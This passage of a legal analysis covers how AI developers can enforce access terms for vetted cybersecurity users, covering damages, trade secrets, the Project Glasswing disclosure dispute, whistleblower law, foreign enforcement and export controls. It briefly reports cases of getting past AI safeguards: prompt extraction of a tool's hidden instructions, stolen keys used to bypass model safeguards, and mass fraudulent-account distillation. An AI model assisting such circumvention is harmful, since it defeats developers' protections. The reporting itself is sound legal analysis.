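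The addendum removes the liability limits, so OpenAI can recover more of a loss that it can prove, but the loss is no easier to prove. If a customer had paid $100,000 over the previous year, the usual cap would limit OpenAI's recovery to that amount. Without the cap, OpenAI could recover all of a proven $400,000 loss caused by the customer's carelessness with a key, which is $300,000 more. Removing the cap would make no difference if OpenAI could prove only $80,000, because that is already below the cap.

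When losses are very large, a developer can in practice recover only what the customer is able to pay. A security firm with $2 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay a $20 million indemnity, even if it agreed to one. Developers could require insurance or a deposit, but OpenAI's addendum includes neither requirement.

### Injunctions

An injunction can be more useful than damages while there is still something to protect. An American court generally considers whether the developer faces harm that money could not repair, whether an order would cause more hardship than it prevents, and whether it would serve the public interest. To get a temporary order before trial, the developer must also show that it is likely to win. English courts consider similar questions, but before trial they usually require the developer to show only that there is a serious issue to be tried.

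The developer's loss is hard to measure, which helps the developer's case because it suggests that damages would be inadequate. It also helps that the customer acknowledges in OpenAI's general agreement that damages would be inadequate, although a judge can disagree.

In an emergency, a US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side. The order usually lasts up to 14 days. Anyone who disobeys it is in contempt of court and may face fines or prison. An engineer who doesn't expect to pay damages might take those penalties more seriously.

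Developers can close a customer's account without a court, but they might want an injunction ordering the customer to hand over screenshots, delete model outputs, name the people it sent them to, or withhold details of a flaw until a patch is ready. For the last of these, the developer would need a contractual duty to enforce, and the general confidentiality clauses do not provide one. No contract can prohibit certain disclosures, as the next section explains.

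A court order can stop information from spreading only if the developer hears about the leak in time. Once the information is widely available, an order against one person achieves little, and judges may refuse to make it. In 1988 the House of Lords would not stop British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former MI5 officer's memoir, because the book was already on sale abroad.

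### Trade secrets and the people who receive them

A contract claim works only against people who signed the contract, but a trade-secret claim can also work against others. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can ask for an injunction and for damages, which are either its losses plus the wrongdoer's gains or a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add as much as twice those damages.

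Model files and unreleased technical details could qualify as trade secrets. A defendant would look for lapses in the developer's own security, and an obvious one is Anthropic's exposure of details about Mythos in a public database. The developer would have a harder time claiming the findings as its own secrets, because under both companies' contracts they belong to the customer.

Publication can end a trade secret even if the person who published it broke the law. A California appeal court ruled this way in 2004 in a case about DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The DVD industry's licensing body had won an injunction against people who reposted the program, including Andrew Bunner. The appeal court overturned the injunction because the program had probably spread too widely to be secret by the time the first judge ruled. Meta would have faced the same difficulty with LLaMA within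 weeks. The original leaker may still owe damages, but the owner cannot make the information secret again.

Someone who receives a leaked secret is generally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly or broken a duty by passing it on. This requirement was an obstacle for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when it sued OpenAI.

In August 2025 xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* notes that the court granted a temporary restraining order against Li after finding that xAI was likely to succeed. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential information to their new jobs there.

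Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (quoted in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the employees used anything stolen once they worked there. According to Schrager's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, Lin also refused to hold OpenAI vicariously liable, partly because the employees had not yet joined it at the time of the alleged theft.

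xAI filed a new complaint that concentrated on how OpenAI had recruited Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed that as well, this time without permission to amend. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, she regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. Treating them as encouragement to steal could expose any employer that asked about previous work.

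Lin was ruling on whether xAI had alleged enough to continue, so she did not decide whether any of its secrets had reached OpenAI. The evidence a plaintiff in this position needs is probably inside the rival's systems, but the plaintiff normally cannot demand to see it until the court lets its complaint proceed. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points to the difficulty of showing that a particular stolen file or method had influenced anything inside a finished model, a further problem xAI would have faced later.

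A developer would face much the same difficulty if an engineer at a vetted user brought notes on a restricted model to a rival. It would need specific evidence, such as a message in which the rival asked for the notes. It could also write to the rival as soon as it learned of the leak, identifying the material and explaining that the engineer had no right to share it. The rival could not then claim ignorance if it later used the notes, though the developer would still have to prove that the rival had used them.

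### Are AI terms of use enforceable at all?

The claims so far depend on a court being willing to enforce the contract's restrictions. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubted that courts would enforce many AI terms of use. They found that developers had suspended accounts, but that none had yet sought monetary penalties or an injunction to enforce such terms.

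Software companies can often sue customers who break a licence for copyright infringement. Henderson and Lemley think that AI companies mostly cannot, because copyright requires a human author and an automated process produces both a model's outputs and the numbers that make up the model. AI companies therefore have to rely on contract law, which in the United States is mainly state law. Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

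Courts disagree about how far copyright law overrides contracts. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract between two parties was different enough from copyright to be enforceable. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, and the court would not let it use a contract to gain similar control. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel with AI companies that give customers ownership of a model's outputs but forbid them to train a competing model on those outputs.

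They also rely on Judge William Alsup's 2024 ruling against X, the social network, which had sued the company Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup held that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. But he said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties".

An individually negotiated Glasswing or Enterprise Agreement fits that description well. OpenAI's addendum is harder to place because it is a standard form. Still, OpenAI approves each organisation separately, and the person who submits the form must confirm that they have the necessary internal approvals. Ordinary users are in a very different position, and Newman and Sawicki (2026) observe in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few of them read the terms. A company that went through OpenAI's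 process would struggle to convince a judge that it had not agreed to the addendum.

Whether copyright law preempts a contract term also depends on what the term covers. A ban on sharing a key controls who can use a service, and an NDA creates a duty of secrecy, so neither looks much like copyright. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that trade-secret law has avoided preemption, and they expect narrow rules against harmful use to fare better than restrictions on competition. The most vulnerable term in a vetted user's contract is probably the ban on collecting the model's answers to imitate it. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, and courts are divided on whether a contract can forbid it.

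Two of their practical objections apply fully to vetted users. A contract does not bind outsiders who receive the material, and the developer's damages may be hard to establish even when the breach is clear. Developers may also be reluctant to sue. Many of them trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes perhaps in breach of those sites' terms, and a ruling that made terms of use easier to enforce could be used against them.

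Henderson and Lemley are more optimistic about claims against people who get around a login. Since the Supreme Court narrowed the federal computer-hacking statute in 2021, breaking a website's rules is not enough on its own to violate it, but using someone else's password still might be. Companies can sue under the statute if they have suffered at least $5,000 in certain losses, including the cost of investigating. This may be the best claim against outsiders such as the Discord group that used Mythos Preview, because it does not require them to have signed anything.

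## Which disclosures can a contract not forbid?

Several laws let people report wrongdoing to the authorities even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Those laws give much less protection to a company that wants to warn another company about a software flaw, because having a flaw is not usually illegal. The 2026 dispute over Project Glasswing was about such warnings, and Anthropic settled it by changing its contracts.

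### What Glasswing partners could not share

In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected partners to share information with each other where they could, and promised to publish what it had learned within 90 days. But partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz, though the exact wording of that requirement is private.

The terms did not stop partners from fixing their own products. Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser and released patches for 271 flaws on 21 April, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The terms were a problem for software that many organisations use. If JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, found a flaw in a payments program that hundreds of small banks also ran, the terms apparently stopped it from telling them.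 Quartz had reported that banks with access were passing findings to community and regional banks, so some warnings may have gone out anyway.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the company to nullify part of its NDA with partners. His office published the letter on 18 May with an announcement, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). As Gottheimer understood it, the NDA prevented partners from telling any other organisation about critical vulnerabilities. He did not claim that this was illegal, but argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that relied on similar software, after appropriate vetting. He also urged OpenAI to let participants in Trusted Access for Cyber share what they found.

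Anthropic replied that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections. The partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Anthropic also denied that there had ever been a specific Glasswing NDA, but this makes little difference because a confidentiality clause in a larger contract is as binding as a separate NDA.

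The partners' request explains only part of the restriction. A bank that fears attackers needs Anthropic and the other partners to keep quiet about the bank's security flaws, but the bank can keep quiet about them without a contract. Partners may also have wanted to bind one another, because many of them run the same software, and if one announced a flaw in Linux, it could expose the rest. Without the contract's text, outsiders cannot tell whether partners asked for a ban this wide or Anthropic's lawyers widened it.

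Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but the dates make that doubtful. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new rules the week before, and Quartz reports that he sent the letter on 18 May. He may have raised the matter privately before then.

Under the new rules, partners could generally disclose that they were in Glasswing and could choose whether to share findings, tools, code and best practices. Babu says they could share these with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and government agencies, maintainers of open-source software, the media and the public. Partners still had to follow responsible-disclosure norms, which usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details.

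In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members to the least restricted tier of a wider scheme with its own terms. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), permits coordinated disclosure within the programme's rules, in which the finder reports a flaw to the software's maker and they agree when to publish it. The guide does not mention one bank warning another, so a member would need to check the terms it accepted. OpenAI's addendum permits responsible disclosure, and OpenAI has said it wants participants to "share what they discover".

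### Unpatched flaws and people who need a warning

Partners had good reason to fear exposing unpatched flaws. An attacker who reads that a particular feature of a program is unsafe knows where to look, and a capable model can then do much of the work of finding and exploiting the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview produced a working attack on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases.

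Patches also arrive slowly. In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

By November, only 217 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported were labeled "fixed", according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The count may miss some repairs, since Anthropic said in May that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Not every finding is a real danger, either. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

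Slow patching also strengthens the case for warning people. A hospital that learns its remote-login program has a serious flaw can switch the program off, restrict who can reach it, or watch it more closely until a patch arrives, all without knowing how an attack would work. Without the warning, it stays exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently, and independent discovery becomes more likely as comparable models spread.

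Anthropic could hardly have passed on every warning itself. Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), based on a survey of only some partners. Critics cited in The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* complain that even under the new rules, an outside organisation hears only what a partner chooses to tell it. Secrecy also makes the programme hard to assess. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches odd and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

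### Laws that override an NDA

Customers must pass their confidentiality duties on to their staff, so the developer's restriction often ends up in an agreement between an employee and their employer, where most whistleblower laws apply. For example, an engineer at a bank with Mythos access might learn that the bank has ignored a flaw exposing customers' records and lied to investors about it.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (in Title 18 of the U.S. Code) protects any individual, so it covers the bank's engineer as well as the developer's own staff. The engineer faces no liability under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must give notice of this immunity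 in their confidentiality agreements with staff. If an employer doesn't, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who wasn't notified.

The immunity refers only to trade-secret law, so the bank might still sue for breach of contract, although a court could refuse to enforce the NDA against someone who reported a crime. The immunity would not cover an engineer who warned a hospital about a flaw, because the hospital's security staff are neither government officials nor lawyers.

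The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to stop an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects the bank's engineer, the developer's staff and even customers. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million because it had asked clients to sign agreements that stopped them from approaching the SEC on their own initiative. The engineer could tell the SEC about the lies told to investors, but the rule would not cover a report about the flaw alone.

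State laws on concealing unlawful conduct mostly regulate what employers can ask of their own workers. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, limits agreements that would stop workers from discussing unlawful workplace acts, such as harassment. Another California law stops employers from forbidding staff to report suspected violations to the government. These laws protect an engineer working in California against the bank, and Anthropic's California staff against Anthropic.

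California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, protects only some of a developer's own employees. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from the protections. The law would not protect the bank's engineer or an employee of the contractor through which the Discord group reached Mythos. It probably does protect some staff at Google, which also develops frontier models, but only when they report on Google, not Anthropic.

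A developer's contracts cannot stop these employees from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The text published by Counsel Stack (2025) covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to journalists or other businesses. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a cyberattack counts if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who personally directed a leaked model to attack hospitals would probably fall outside that part of the definition, however much harm the attack did.

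The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much larger group, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. An engineer at a vetted user in Germany therefore has the same protection as a developer's employee there. The breach must be in certain areas of law, including financial services, data protection and network security. The EU's AI Act extends the protection to reports of breaches of that act. Someone who reasonably believes a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause, and no contract can waive this protection. Whistleblowers normally have to report to an authority before going public, unless, for example, the public is in imminent danger.

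The directive also forbids retaliation against the organisation the person works for, and lists early termination of a contract for goods or services as an example. A developer could therefore break the law by cutting off a German bank because one of the bank's engineers had reported the developer to a regulator.

These laws protect individuals who report illegal conduct, mostly to authorities, so none of them would normally have helped a Glasswing partner that wanted to warn hospitals about an unpatched flaw. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did give companies legal protection for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but it expressly left their contracts with each other in force.

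The partner could still argue that enforcing the clause would violate public policy. American courts can refuse to enforce a term when the public interest clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, but the partner could not be sure of winning before it sent the warning. The developer could also withdraw the partner's access, and a partner that relied on the model might keep quiet for that reason alone.

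### How broad should the clause be?

The easiest confidentiality clause to write covers everything connected with the programme. Leaking a briefing would almost certainly breach it, but read literally, it also forbids warning hospitals or reporting to the SEC.

The usual exception for legally required disclosures often doesn't cover whistleblowers or companies that send warnings, because they usually act voluntarily. The 2024 version of Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, let a recipient disclose what the law or a court required, such as in response to a subpoena, normally after notifying the other side. In 2016 the SEC fined BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, $265,000, partly over severance agreements that allowed disclosure only when the law required it and with notice to the company. Anthropic's terms governed dealings between businesses, but a customer that copied such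 wording into its staff agreements could have the same problem.

A contract can avoid most of this problem with one sentence stating that nothing in it limits legally protected reports. Warnings between companies are harder to provide for, because the contract must specify what a partner may share, with whom and when.

Anthropic's May revision relied on responsible-disclosure norms for this. The industry convention, which Anthropic follows for its own discoveries, is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes within those 90 days. That convention does not settle whether a partner can send a private warning on day five. Suppose a bank tells 300 hospitals to switch off file sharing in a named program, without explaining why. The bank could say that it revealed nothing an attacker could use. The developer could answer that the warning showed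 attackers where to look, and that one of the 300 recipients was bound to pass it on. Both positions are reasonable, so a cautious bank might not send the warning.

A more precise clause could let the partner give the software's maker full details immediately. After a week, the partner could tell organisations that run the software which version is affected and how to protect themselves. It could publish the rest under the usual 90-day convention. The contract could also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that security teams already use to show how widely a recipient may share information.

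Precise permissions also give a deliberate leaker an excuse. An engineer who told a criminal which version of a program was vulnerable could claim to have sent an ordinary warning. The developer could make that claim harder to defend by requiring partners to send warnings through a named security contact and record who received them.

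## Can the terms be enforced against a foreign organisation?

Suppose the software company in the earlier example, whose engineer gave away an API key, is based outside the United States. The American developer still has its $400,000 claim and can still close the account itself. To collect the money, it usually needs help from a court in a country where the company has assets, and its chances vary a lot by country.

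### Bringing the claim

The contract should specify which law applies and who decides disputes. If it names Californian law and arbitration in San Francisco, most foreign courts will respect both choices in a deal between businesses. If it names neither, the foreign organisation may sue first in its own country and ask a court there to declare that it did nothing wrong. Choosing Californian law does not override mandatory local rules, such as the EU's protection for whistleblowers.

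The developer must then serve the company, meaning formally notify it of the claim. Court papers for a Chinese company normally have to go through China's Ministry of Justice under the Hague Service Convention of 1965, which can take a year or more. A contract can avoid that delay by setting another method of notice. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou SinoType* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed to accept legal notices by courier, then ignored an arbitration that ended in an award of about $414 million. The California Supreme Court held that the agreed method was enough and that the Convention did not apply.

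Evidence is harder to get from China, where the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to hand locally stored data to a foreign court without official approval, and foreign lawyers cannot freely question witnesses. An American judge can still order a Chinese company to produce its records and, if it refuses, assume they would hurt its case. The developer's own logs are enough to prove that someone shared a key, but not what an engineer later told a friend.

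If the company doesn't take part in the arbitration, the arbitrators can still hear the developer's evidence and make an award. The developer should keep proof that it gave the company proper notice, because a foreign court will probably ask for it.

### Judgments and arbitration awards

An arbitration award is usually much easier to enforce abroad than an American court judgment. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in member countries must enforce foreign awards unless one of a few exceptions applies. *Contracting States*, the list on the convention's website, has 172 parties, including the United States, China, South Korea and every EU country.

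The company can resist enforcement if it never validly agreed to arbitrate, had no proper notice, or could not present its case. It can also resist if the arbitrators exceeded their powers or a court in the country where they sat has cancelled the award. It cannot ask the enforcing court to decide the dispute again. The court may refuse on its own initiative if local law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

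Most courts read the public-policy exception narrowly. In 2016 an English court enforced an arbitration award against the Italian football club Palermo that included a penalty for missing a payment on a player. The judge did not think the English rule against penalties was a strong enough reason to block an award under Swiss law. A developer with a fixed sum in its contract might therefore have a better chance of collecting it through arbitration than the penalty rule suggests, provided the arbitrators accept the sum.

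No treaty of similar reach covers court judgments. The closest is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which had 33 parties in May 2025, according to *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement* (2025), a status table from HCCH, the body that oversees the treaty. The parties were the EU and all its member states except Denmark, plus the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. China has not signed. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, so the convention doesn't help enforce a Californian judgment anywhere. It could help a developer's Irish subsidiary collect on an Irish court judgment in the United Kingdom, where the convention took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Withers' *The Hague Judgments Convention entered into force in the United Kingdom*.

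HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) also leaves out much of what a developer might want. It excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, which could include a trade-secret claim. Temporary injunctions do not count as judgments under it, and courts can refuse to enforce damages that go beyond the actual loss.

Where no treaty applies, the developer depends on local law. An English court will generally treat a final American money judgment as a debt, but the developer has to bring a new claim to collect it. For an urgent order, such as one to delete a file, the developer would usually do better to apply directly to a court where the company is.

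### Collecting in China

Chinese courts recognise a foreign judgment if a treaty requires it or if there is reciprocity, meaning that the other country would do the same for a Chinese judgment. China has no such treaty with the United States. In 2017 a court in Wuhan nevertheless enforced a Los Angeles judgment, apparently the first time a Chinese court had enforced an American money judgment. The court found reciprocity because an American court had earlier enforced a judgment from Wuhan's province. A Shanghai court recognised another American judgment the following year.

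Since 2022, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has made reciprocity easier to show. For example, it is now enough that the other country's law would allow recognition of a Chinese judgment. The guidance also lets courts refuse to enforce the part of a damages award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. A Chinese court can therefore enforce an American judgment, but a developer could not count on this when signing the contract.

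Arbitration awards are more likely to be enforced. A lower Chinese court needs the Supreme People's Court's approval to refuse a foreign award, and refusals on public-policy grounds are rare. In 2008, a court in Jinan refused an award on those grounds because the arbitrators had contradicted earlier rulings by Chinese courts. A Chinese company could try to block an award in the same way by getting a favourable ruling at home before the arbitration ends.

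The organisation could also move its money. A developer worried about that might choose arbitration in Hong Kong over San Francisco. Since 2019, parties to many Hong Kong arbitrations have been able to ask mainland Chinese courts to freeze assets before the award, a right that arbitration in San Francisco doesn't give.

### How long it takes and how much comes back

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, supplied control systems to Sinovel, then one of China's largest wind turbine makers. In 2011 Sinovel stopped accepting deliveries, and AMSC discovered that Sinovel had recruited an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to steal source code. AMSC sought more than $1.2 billion through arbitration in Beijing and lawsuits in Chinese courts.

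The case was still unresolved in January 2018, when an American jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. Sinovel settled that July for $57.5 million and finished paying by the end of the year. After seven years, AMSC had recovered about a tenth of its estimated losses, and it had the added pressure of a criminal prosecution, which a developer cannot arrange for itself.

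Motorola Solutions sued the Chinese radio maker Hytera in Chicago in 2017. Three engineers had left Motorola's Malaysian office for Hytera about nine years earlier and taken thousands of confidential documents with them. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which the judge later reduced to $543.7 million. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy three months after the verdict.

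In 2024 an appeals court upheld most of the award but ordered a recalculation of the copyright damages. It also held that the Defend Trade Secrets Act could reach Hytera's sales outside the United States, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. That ruling helps a developer whose secrets a foreign company uses abroad, as long as part of the wrongdoing takes place in the United States.

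Hytera paid most readily when it risked further trouble with the American court. In September 2023, days after the judge held it in contempt for missing royalty payments, Hytera put $56 million into a third-party escrow account. The money was for royalties, not the jury's damages, and came more than six years after Motorola sued. In 2024 the judge banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day for pursuing a related case in Shenzhen. Hytera moved to withdraw the case, and the appeals court paused the sanctions within weeks.

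Both disputes involved product designs that stayed valuable for years. Anthropic forecast that Mythos Preview's lead would last a year at most. If so, a similar lawsuit would end long after the secret had lost most of its value.

The sums in the earlier example are also too small to justify pursuing a claim abroad. If arbitration and enforcement abroad cost $250,000 and the developer has a 50% chance of collecting its $400,000, it can expect to lose $50,000 by suing (0.5 × $400,000 − $250,000). A foreign customer's lawyers can do the same calculation, so the threat of a claim may not deter the customer. A valid fixed sum of $5 million would make the claim worth bringing, which may be the best argument for including one in a foreign customer's contract.

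### Have developers sued foreign companies?

By early December 2026, no developer of a leading general-purpose model was publicly known to have sued a foreign organisation for breaking its terms, despite many alleged breaches. Most of these involve distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It called this a violation of its terms and urged companies and policymakers to take coordinated action (Fortune, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to generate nearly 29 million more exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). OpenAI made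 a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The developers sought help from one another and from the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In July the US government threatened sanctions. The Chinese government called the threat baseless and accused American companies of training on Chinese data (The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026)).

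Variant, an investment firm that favours distillation as a check on the largest developers, argues in its legal analysis *License to Distill* that Anthropic could win a judgment against the Chinese companies but would rarely be able to enforce it. The analysis calls such claims "a right without a remedy". It also points out that a company training on Claude's answers may have bought them from a reseller, and so have no contract with Anthropic to break.

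The terms are easier to enforce against a foreign vetted user than against a laboratory that Anthropic refuses to serve. The developer has checked who the user is, has a direct contract with it, and can ask where it keeps its assets before granting access. A Korean or German company with American customers also has more to lose than such a laboratory by not paying an award against it.

At least one smaller developer, OpenEvidence, has sued a foreign company. OpenEvidence makes an AI tool for doctors, and in 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian rival, in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had signed up with an American doctor's credentials and used carefully worded prompts to extract the tool's hidden instructions. Its claims included breach of the terms of use. This seems to be the lawsuit over jailbreaking that, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj,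 2026), settled before a court ruled on the merits.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen API keys to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI models it hosts and had resold the access. It later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft relied mainly on laws against hacking and racketeering, so it did not need a contract with them. The court let it seize a website the group used, which disrupted the scheme even if Microsoft never collects any money.

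### When local law requires disclosure

A company cannot keep a promise of secrecy if its own government requires it to disclose the information. Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report security vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. This may be before a patch is ready.

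FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from an American think tank that takes a hard line on China, says the duty also covers researchers. The text of the rules only encourages people who find flaws in other companies' products to report them, but not reporting them can have consequences. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used worldwide, and told its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

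FDD adds that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and that many companies voluntarily report flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security in return for financial benefits. A developer therefore has reason to fear that a flaw reported for repair will reach state hackers before users get the patch.

The Chinese rule also affects foreign companies that sell software in China. Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025, but a German maker of factory software could be a vetted user and sell its product in China. If it used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in that product, the Chinese rule would give it two days to report the flaw. Anthropic's general terms would allow that report. Under a stricter programme rule, like Glasswing's original one, the company might have to break either its contract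 or Chinese law.

The company would probably obey the regulator. Suing it for that would be difficult, because many confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an award that punished a company for following Chinese law. Raising the fixed sum would make little difference. The contract could require the company to warn the developer before reporting, which might give the software's users a day or two to protect themselves.

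The Chinese rules also bar anyone who finds an unpublished flaw from passing it to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker, so a Chinese subsidiary that shared its findings with Anthropic or other Glasswing partners could break the law. The dependable solution is to withhold the information in the first place, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it stopped giving Chinese partners technical details of flaws that hackers were not yet exploiting.

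The EU has a narrower reporting duty. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. A flaw that only Mythos has found would not normally qualify.

### Government users

A foreign government may also be protected by state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another country or seize its property. Most countries make an exception for commercial dealings. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally allows courts to hear a claim over a government's commercial activity if that activity has a sufficient link to the United States, and to enforce an arbitration award if the government agreed to arbitrate.

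A ministry that buys access to a model is probably making a commercial contract, although it might argue that using the model for national defence is not commerce. The developer can reduce the uncertainty by getting two waivers of immunity from the government, one for the claim and one for the seizure of property, because courts often treat them separately. Embassies, military equipment and central-bank reserves usually remain protected.

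Collecting from a state-owned body can take even longer than collecting from a private company. Devas, an Indian satellite business, won $562.5 million in 2015 in an arbitration against Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. The US Supreme Court removed one obstacle to enforcement in June 2025, but the parties went back to a lower court to argue about the others.

International bodies have their own protections against enforcement. Nobody can seize the EU's assets without permission from the EU's own Court of Justice, and that protection extends to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that Anthropic had invited to join Glasswing. A developer dealing with such a body would have to rely mainly on being able to revoke access.

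### Export controls and the June 2026 directive

Techzine reports that Anthropic told ENISA in June 2026 that access was no longer possible, after the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models.

The government did this with export controls, which limit what people may send or disclose to foreigners. Under the "deemed export" rule, even showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, as Lawfare explains.

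The order of 12 June was such a letter. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check nationalities that fast. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* reports that parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5.

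A second letter on 26 June restored Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter exempted foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic, but left Fable 5 restricted. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose them. The original order had not named the older Mythos Preview, and at least some Glasswing members kept using it while the controls were in force.

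Anthropic can forgive a customer's breach of contract or negotiate a payment, but it could not waive the government's order. If someone defies such an order, the government can prosecute without proving that the developer lost money. It can also forbid American firms to supply an offending company that has no American assets, which doesn't require a foreign court's help.

The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government would have an easier case against someone who had copied the model files to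 a foreign server.

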